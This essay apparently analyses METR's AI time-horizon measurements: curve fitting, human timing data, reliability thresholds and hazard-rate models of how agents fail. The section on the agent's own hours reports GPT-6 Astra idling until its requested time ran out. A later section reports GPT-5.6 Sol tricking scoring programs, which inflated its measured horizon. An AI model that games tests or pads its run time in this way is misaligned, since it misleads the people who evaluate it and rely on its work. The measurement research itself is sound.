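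A comparison by Fithian suggests that much of the difference in b between models is noise. Fithian tested METR's original method, which gives every AI its own b, against a version in which all of them share one. On data held back from the fit, the shared version did better on all but one of 12 measures. Newer models may still be more uneven, so that their success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer.

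Another problem is that Fithian found tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. If GPT-5 succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks, it should do only slightly better on 4-minute tasks, so a 95% success rate there looks too high. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The 50% horizon is the method's most reliable number, but it is also the furthest from what an employer means by "can do the job".

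### From GPT-4 to the 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite called Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the values below come from METR's announcement post (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

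| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 | METR |
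| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Unreliable at this length | Faster, Please! |

The same GPT-5 model has a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes here and 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example because METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 between the two estimates. These changes raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The new values mostly lie inside the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence of the method's precision. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the January values.

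Even so, GPT-4's estimated horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred to match that of Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon because a suite whose tasks are easy for their length gives every model a longer horizon, which shifts the trend line up without making it much steeper.

The intervals also widened as the method reached its limit. For GPT-4, the upper end is about twice the estimate, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is more than five times. To place the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails, and by early 2026 the tasks that models failed were getting scarce. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, 31 took people eight hours or more. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from inside METR, 19 took longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus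 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve never falls clearly below 50% within the data, so the crossing point depends on how steeply the formula falls beyond the last task. Passing or failing a single hard task could then move the estimate by hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview. The 16 hours therefore reflect the length of the available tasks more than the model's actual time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones.

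### The longer suite

The update by Kinniment and colleagues of 20 November 2026 added the longer tasks, along with some more open-ended work that depends on judgment, on which models still fell short of people. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. The doubling time in the 2025 paper was about seven months.

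If the old series kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would rise from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 46 hours in September. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with a horizon of about a work week, which is comparable if it is a 50% horizon like the others. The match is reassuring, although some of it must be luck, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem but make the timing problem worse. Fithian says that METR typically gets about four attempts at a task. If four people each spend a week on a task, that is 160 hours of paid work, so all of the 2,529 hours behind the 2025 paper would cover about 16 week-long tasks. For the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the rest, so long time horizons often depend on someone's judgement of how long a person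 would take.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, objected to the graph soon after it appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he accepts that some of METR's work makes sense but thinks human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is.

How long a task takes a person doesn't always predict how hard it is for a computer. Most people need a long time to multiply two twenty-digit numbers by hand, but a computer does it almost instantly. A person can see in a second that a colleague's email is angry, which was hard for computers until recently. If METR had filled its suite with long multiplication, a pocket calculator would have a horizon of many hours. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR chooses, and a horizon of "two hours" doesn't mean much unless the kind of task is specified.

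Human time is still useful for the tasks METR chose. Kwa and colleagues averaged all their models' success on each task and compared it with the logarithm of human time. The correlation was 0.91, stronger than the average correlation of 0.73 between two models' results. They take this as a sign that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. The comparison slightly favors human time, because averaging over many models removes noise that remains when two single models are compared. But a correlation that strong would be very surprising if time and difficulty had little to do with each other.

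Fithian's reanalysis reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures, then plotted it against human time. Human time was a good signal of difficulty overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the plot was flat.

An alternative is to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results instead of human time. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't require timing people. But nobody can tell from a score such as 150 what the system could do for them. Fithian describes this as a trade-off between breadth and interpretability. Either measure would suit the claim that agency is a matter of degree, since both are continuous. Human time has the advantage that people can argue about whether a given horizon is long enough.

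The objection is strongest for a single task, since a three-hour proof and a three-hour search for a fault count the same on the curve. A horizon is an average over a collection of tasks, so using it to decide whether an agent can do a particular job would be a mistake.

### The people behind the human times

Another critic, Nathan Witkin, thinks the human timings rest on a sample that is too small and biased. METR's own data support his objection. Fithian reports that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

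Some of these biases shorten the measured horizons and others lengthen them. METR drops failed attempts, and on HCAST it kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts. If the people who give up are the slower ones, the recorded times are too short, and so is every model's horizon. The bonus for speed also shortens the times. But METR's hires are new to each project, and Kwa and colleagues found that on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' horizons would be much shorter if measured against the maintainers' times.

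Witkin also rejects the common defence that other benchmarks show similar growth. In Transformer, a publication about AI, he argues that many of those benchmarks rely on annotators' guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If every graph has the same faults, the graphs aren't independent evidence and their agreement proves little. This seems right to me, though it doesn't show whether the faults overstate or understate the growth.

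METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, tests how much the timings matter by treating them as uncertain and recalculating the horizons and the doubling time. It allows for failed attempts, for averages that rest on a few people, and for tasks that no person completed.

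| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each time | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Less than 10% |
| Count failed attempts | 28% to 47% longer | Less than 10% |
| Make every time wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Less than 10% |

The last row follows from the formula. If every human time is 2.3 times what METR recorded, every t in the curve is multiplied by 2.3, and the fit gives the same b and an h 2.3 times larger. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would become more than five hours, or about one hour if the recorded times were 2.3 times too long. GPT-4's horizon would change by the same factor, so the doubling time and the ratio between the two horizons would stay the same.

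An error that depends on task length, however, would distort the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have found stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times too short only for the long tasks. This can't be tested with the public data. Suppose the best models went from tasks of two recorded hours to tasks of 16, which is three doublings, but the 16-hour tasks would have taken people of ordinary skill 32 hours. The models would then have made four doublings in the same period, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

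Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from annotators' guesses of how long each repair would take. Those horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. The annotators had underestimated the easiest repairs, which made the weaker models look worse, and progress look faster, than they were.

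The reanalysis also leaves METR's choice of tasks unchanged, though that choice affects the estimated speed of growth more than the human times do. When METR changed the suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, a larger shift than any ErnestScribbler got by changing the human times. So Witkin's complaint about the sample of people is a good reason to doubt any particular horizon, but a weaker reason to doubt that horizons are growing quickly.

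A 2.3-fold error in the horizons is also smaller than it sounds when models improve this fast. It amounts to about 1.2 doublings at 3.6 months each, so if METR has timed the wrong people, the best models reached any given task length a little over four months earlier or later than its chart indicates.

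## How the choice of threshold changes the date agents arrived

OpenAI's third level has no set threshold, so anyone who says agents have arrived is choosing one. A usable threshold needs at least a task length and a success rate. The lowest meaningful one is probably one minute at 50%, because METR's tasks under a minute don't require agency. GPT-4 passed that in March 2023 with a horizon of about three and a half minutes, 16 months before OpenAI's leaders put the company at level 1. A cautious employer might ask for a working week at 80%, but the best 80% horizon on METR's suite up to spring 2026 was about three hours.

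### The first model past each mark

The table uses four lengths of human time, including 24 hours (three working days, which is one reading of Bloomberg's "several days") and 40 hours (a working week). The dates are the models' release dates.

| Length of task | First model past it at 50% | First model past it at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (almost exactly 1 hour, before the March 2026 correction) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (1 hour 10 minutes) |
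| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (about 12 hours) | Not shown |
| 24 hours | Not shown on the old suite; by press accounts of the longer suite, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, at the latest | Not shown |
| 40 hours | Not shown on the old suite; by press accounts, GPT-6 Astra at about this length | Not shown |

Agents arrived in February 2025 if the threshold is a 50% success rate on hour-long tasks, but nobody has shown that they have arrived if it is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a full workday.

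Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve fitting included a mistaken penalty on steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong model, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes.

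The one-hour row is therefore slightly uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 estimates, but 56 minutes on the older suite. A stricter reading would use o3, which reached two hours in April 2025. In the 80% column, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) had a horizon of 55 minutes before the correction. The correction may have raised it above one hour, two months ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

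The eight-hour mark is shakier still. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, and the 12-hour estimate shrinks under several reasonable changes to the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit a different kind of curve | Down to about 8 hours |
| Allow for noise in the human times | Roughly 8½ hours, very uncertain |

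Most of the drop on the private tasks comes from RE-Bench, whose problems are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model is generally good at optimisation problems like these. METR thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14½ hours to about eight or 20.

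If Claude Opus 4.6 falls short of eight hours, the next candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours. That would move the date by two months, whereas choosing a different threshold can easily move it by a year or more.

The "not shown" cells in the 50% column are due more to the length of the tasks than to the models' abilities. The old suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not show a 40-hour horizon. Lee says METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, and doubts it could find many experienced ones for tasks of several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

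The press reports behind the GPT-6 Astra entries don't give a success rate, so the 50% in those entries is an assumption. In April 2026, Lee had expected week-long tasks in 2027, assuming horizons would keep doubling every six or seven months.

The 80% column relies entirely on extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, so a steady trend would have put a model over that mark around September 2026. Naam's comparison of benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's internal work implies an 80% horizon of just under nine hours this autumn. He rejects this estimate because OpenAI's own research tasks give an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, even after his adjustments. On those tasks, no model would have passed the one-hour mark at 80%.

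### How far a higher success rate moves the date

The gap between the two columns follows a simple rule. Call the threshold L, the doubling time D, and the ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon r. When the best 50% horizon reaches L, the best 80% horizon is only L/r. It reaches L once the 50% horizon has grown to r × L. Growing by a factor of r takes log₂ r doublings, so:

gap between the dates = D × log₂ r

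The task length L cancels out of the calculation, so requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the arrival of agents by the same number of months whether the task takes an hour or a week.

GPT-5's first estimated horizons at the two thresholds were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, or 2.46 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a gap of about 9 months. The Decoder reported horizons of 289 and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 10.7 and a gap of about 12 months.

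These two answers are closer than they look. On the enlarged suite of January 2026, GPT-5's ratio rises to 6.7 and Claude Opus 4.5's falls to 7.6, and the gaps become about 10 and 10½ months. The original three-month difference was probably mostly noise in the slopes. A shared slope predicts better in both METR's test and Fithian's.

If the ratio changes over time, the relevant ratio is that of the model that makes the later crossing. In the one-hour row, that model is Claude Opus 4.6, whose ratio of about 10 predicts a gap of 12 months. The gap in the table is also 12 months, from February 2025 to February 2026, though it would be eight months if the right pair were o3 and GPT-5.2.

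The rule also depends on the doubling time. With the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper, GPT-5's ratio would give a gap of 17 months. METR's January suite gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which shortens the gap to about seven months. The choice of success rate therefore matters less when horizons grow faster.

The same reasoning works for other success rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for each doubling of task length. That means that when a task gets twice as long, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 (e to the power 0.6). At 50% success the odds are even, and at 80% they are four to one in favour. Getting from one to the other takes ln 4 / 0.6, or 2.3 doublings. This gives a ratio of about five, which is also what Kwa and colleagues found. For a success rate p:

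gap = D × ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6

| Success rate required | Doublings after the 50% date | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 95% | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months |
| 98% | 6.5 | 23 months | 45 months |

In its note on the limits of the measure, METR writes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or better, when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. By the estimate in the 98% row, agents reach any given task length for such work about two years after the headline date.

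The last two rows are unreliable, though, because the curve fits short tasks badly. It predicts that a capable model will almost never fail a task of a minute or two, but real models occasionally do. A model that failed one task in 30 for reasons unrelated to length would have no 98% horizon, even if its 50% horizon kept doubling for years.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% success threshold arbitrary. He answers the worry that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph by noting that plenty of room is left at 80% and more at 95%. He is right that we can learn little from the 50% threshold about whether anyone could rely on the model.

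But a 50% success rate is sometimes high enough for practical use. Suppose a task takes a person t hours and checking the agent's attempt takes c hours. If the attempt fails, the person does the task anyway. Trying the agent first saves time on average whenever its success rate is above c/t. For a four-hour job with a 15-minute check, that is about 6%. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the agent saves time only if no one checks its work. So the success rate an agent needs depends on how easily someone can check the work and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do, and both vary a lot between jobs of the same length.

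### Counting the agent's own hours

"Several days" may have always meant the time the agent itself spends working. On that reading, agents arrived earlier, perhaps in 2025. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, cites Anthropic's late-2025 claim that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built an entire Slack-like workplace chat app without human intervention.

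Thirty hours is more than three working days but well short of three days around the clock. METR estimated much shorter horizons for the best Claude models of late 2025, about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five for Claude Opus 4.5. The thirty-hour run and METR's estimates can both be right, because an agent can build a chat app's many features one after another, and a company choosing an example to publicise will choose a run that went well. But the date agents reached 24 hours differs by most of a year depending on whether it is based on the publicised run or METR's estimates.

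The bigger problem with a run-time threshold is that an agent can pass it by doing nothing. In the AgentTime benchmark, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave every agent each of 222 tasks three times and varied the run time they requested. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

GPT-6 Astra was on time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable ran less than twice as long, while Astra ran 12 times as long.

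Astra's use of the extra time is less impressive. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the work and then told the computer to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. On tasks that required taking actions, the researchers looked at 49 runs that ended on time and found only 11 in which the result was still changing near the end or a necessary job was still running.

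Re-checking can be useful, so those 74 runs weren't necessarily wasted, but the scores suggest the extra time usually achieved little. Between the shortest and longest requests, Astra's score stayed the same on 64% of tasks and improved on 23%. The extra time did sometimes help, as on one task with ordinary desktop software, where Fable scored 36% when the request was for 15 minutes and 100% when it was for an hour.

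Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than about eight hours, so the benchmark provides very little evidence about work that takes several days. It does show why run time can't define a level by itself. A threshold of several days would admit an agent that sat idle for three days and exclude a better one that finished in an afternoon. A run-time threshold would need a second test of what the agent did in that time, and most of the difficulty would be in that test.

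### When the agent cheats

A threshold also needs a rule for how to count cheating. In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and tricks the scoring program twice. If the tricks count as failures, its success rate is two in six, or 33%. If METR leaves them out, it is two in four, or 50%. If they count as successes, it is four in six, or 67%. The rule for cheating therefore determines whether the model's success rate at this length is below, at or above the 50% threshold. For the longest tasks in the suite, a moderate change in success rates can multiply the horizon.

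| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | METR's working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Past | Not past | Not past | Not past |
| 71 hours | Past | Past | Past | Not past |
| Over 270 hours | Past | Past | Past | Past |

By the middle figure, agents passed the working-week threshold in June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress. METR didn't regard its June figures as robust. The two larger ones are also far longer than the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the formula.

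The fairest way to count cheated runs depends on what someone wants to know. An employer should count them as failures, because the work isn't done. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do if it tried might leave them out, since a run that takes a shortcut is little evidence of whether the model could have done the job honestly. Counting them as successes is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, although finding a way round a scoring program takes some ability, and someone worried about what a model could get away with would want to know about it. The employer's count is the strictest, and it seems the right one for judging when agents became able to do a day's work for somebody.

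### Milestones that already include a length

OpenAI has since set a more exact milestone than level 3. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. This is similar to Bloomberg's "several days", but here the days clearly refer to human working time, and the definition also specifies the kind of task and that a human directs the work.

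It still lacks a success rate. In October, according to OpenAI, its agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, and tasks of a few days are presumably harder. Unless the intern gets a lot of help, the announcement must rest on a success rate well below 50%. By the table's 50% standard, the intern would not have arrived on OpenAI's research tasks, even though GPT-6 Astra may have passed 24 hours on METR's tasks.

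The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines one of its milestones by a job rather than a task length. The milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could take over all of an AI company's coding, and the group uses a time horizon to estimate when an AI could do this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, at first required a three-year horizon and later cut it to one year.

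On a steady trend, dividing the threshold length by three brings the date forward by only 1.6 doublings, or a little under six months. If horizons reached 40 hours in September 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach one working year (about 2,000 hours) around May 2028 and three working years around November 2028.

The assumed trend affects the arrival date far more than whether the threshold is one year or three. The group's model allows each doubling of the task horizon to be easier than the last, by a factor that the group has to guess. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR points out that changing this factor alone can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050.

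The meaning of a three-year horizon is also unclear. METR asks whether an AI with such a horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no feedback. METR thinks this question has no right answer because its suite has no tasks in which an agent talks to a person along the way.

The group's later milestones are defined by what the AI can do, not by task length. The superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research, and a further stage covers all white-collar work. TheZvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project saying that his median date for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The definition stayed the same, and the date moved mainly because of a METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to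 one, by contrast, changed the threshold itself. Anyone comparing forecasts, or claims that a level has arrived, has to check whether the threshold or the evidence changed.

### Is any length a natural choice?

Much of a threshold is convention, including the task length, the success rate, the kind of task and the rule for cheating. METR also had to choose whose working time counts, whether to include people who gave up, and which average to use. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have made the human times about 25% longer. METR says that conventions like these could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. At the current doubling time, a factor of 1.25 moves the date by only a month or so. Once these choices are fixed, whether a model passes is a matter of fact, even if the measurement is noisy.

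The obvious thresholds, a working day and a working week, measure how long a task takes a person. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two, and its user could easily watch it for that long. If agents are different because they can work for longer than a person will pay attention, the eight-hour threshold doesn't mark the point where they become different.

The most promising way to avoid choosing a task length is to find a break-even point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

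METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised version of the training program. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, or nearly three working days.

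A break-even point is less arbitrary than a round number of hours because an employer would notice it. But it moves when wages or the price of computing change, even if no model improves. The estimate of human costs is also very uncertain, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. The break-even point would probably differ for every kind of work, so it can be used to date the arrival of agents for only one project at a time.

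Tasks may change in kind at some length beyond a working week. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most of the months-long tasks that people do require working with others. A month-long horizon measured only on solitary tasks would leave out much of what makes a month-long project difficult. This is a reason to distrust very long horizons, but it doesn't establish the task length at which a system becomes an agent.

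Infinity is the only threshold that nobody has to choose. METR mentions an argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because a system that could do everything people can would not fall behind them as tasks got longer. An infinite horizon could naturally mark the end of OpenAI's ladder, but agents are only its third step.

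## How agents fail during long tasks

METR's curve falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but METR chose that shape before fitting it, so the smoothness isn't evidence about how agents fail. An agent might have the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, in which case no task length would be special and a continuous scale would suit agents well. Or it might fail rarely up to some limit, such as the end of its context window, and often beyond it, which would look like a distinct stage. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task given that none has occurred so far, would help distinguish these cases.

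### Many small risks

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability p^n. To succeed half the time, it needs a per-step success rate of 0.5^(1/n).

| Steps in the task | Per-step success needed to finish half the time | To finish 80% of the time | To finish 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
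| 10 | 93.3% | 97.8% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.78% | 99.990% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 99.978% | 99.9990% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges this formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s, which is ln s / ln p. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5% the number rises to 138, and at 99.9% to about 690. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Horizons can therefore keep doubling while accuracy on each step improves only slightly.

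This calculation has no task length at which failure suddenly becomes more likely. If agents worked this way, a system with a horizon of 690 steps would differ from one with a horizon of 69 only in how often it makes mistakes.

Real agents break both assumptions. Their accuracy changes as a run goes on, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

### Mistakes and recovery

In a toy model from Wang, Wen and colleagues, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. If the agent never repairs errors, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, about 60% are clean.

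With these numbers, an agent that never repairs its errors has an even chance of having no unrepaired errors after 23 steps. An agent that makes errors at the same rate but can repair them has the same chance after about 130 steps. It repairs five out of six errors before they become fatal, so recovery has about the same effect as making one sixth as many errors. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an agent's horizon might grow quickly if it got better at noticing mistakes, even if it didn't get better at avoiding them.

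There is some evidence that errors make further errors more likely. When GPT-4 edited code in SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, since they make both the first failure and the next more likely. An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* avoids this problem by inserting wrong outputs into the model's history, and the model's later accuracy fell.

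Wang, Wen and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The earliest error that led to each failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure usually became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the damage. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

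If the risk of error were low and constant, these first errors would be spread evenly along the failed runs, with a median near the middle. The early median could mean that the risk falls as a run goes on, but it could also mean that the risk is constant and high, because the first error tends to come early when errors are common. Errors do seem to have been common, since a second, unrelated error contributed to the failure in 34 of the runs. Most of the failed runs failed early if the failure is dated to the first error, but late if it is dated to the symptom.

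Claude, an AI model, read and labelled the 95 runs. The researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human readers on the full set of labels. On 88 runs that people had already labelled, the starting point Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases, but the people had answered a slightly different question by marking the decisive mistake.

### One half-life per agent

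Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of METR's results. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. If the agent has an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a one in four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

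Dividing a task into smaller parts doesn't change the risk of failure, provided that every part has to succeed. One 60-minute job, six 10-minute jobs in a row, and a 20-minute job followed by forty 1-minute jobs all carry the same risk. The agent is also as likely to fail in the next minute after five hours of work as it was at the start, so no particular task length marks a boundary.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. An AI system with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. With METR's original seven-month doubling time, Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the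 lag would be about 22 months.

Ord drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curve, though they have one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which he considered close enough to the 0.32 his curves predict, given the noise.

Later models were further from a constant hazard rate. In the first published estimates, the 80% horizon was 0.18 times the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and 0.09 times for Claude Opus 4.5. If the hazard rate were constant, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes instead of 25, and Claude Opus 4.5's about an hour and a half instead of 27 minutes.

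The exact ratios depend on the fitting method. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data with different weights in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The slopes imply ratios of 0.29 for GPT-5 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older suite, and about 0.18 for both on the enlarged one. Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of 0.10. The 0.09 was therefore probably an extreme estimate, but all of these ratios are below 0.32.

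### A risk that seems to fall

A ratio below 0.32 means that the agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and less often on long ones. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when risk changes with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the overall scale, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for infants, whose risk of death is highest just after birth.

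Every model had a k below 1, meaning its risk of failing per minute fell as it worked. Most had a k of around 0.6, while people doing the same tasks had a k of about 0.37. With a k of 0.6, the risk per minute after an hour is about a fifth of the risk after one minute. For people, it is about a thirteenth. Hamilton found no clear link between k and the size or strength of a model. Newer models had lower risk throughout, but their risk didn't fall any faster as they worked.

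In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. The fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 did not have a k close to the human value, which he had expected from its long 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon.

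The change matters most for very short and very long tasks. In the table, all three curves pass through GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The Weibull and logistic curves also pass through its 80% horizon, which gives the Weibull a k of 0.67.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% | Under 0.001% |
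| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% | 1% |
| METR's logistic | 25 minutes | 30 seconds | 26% | 9% |

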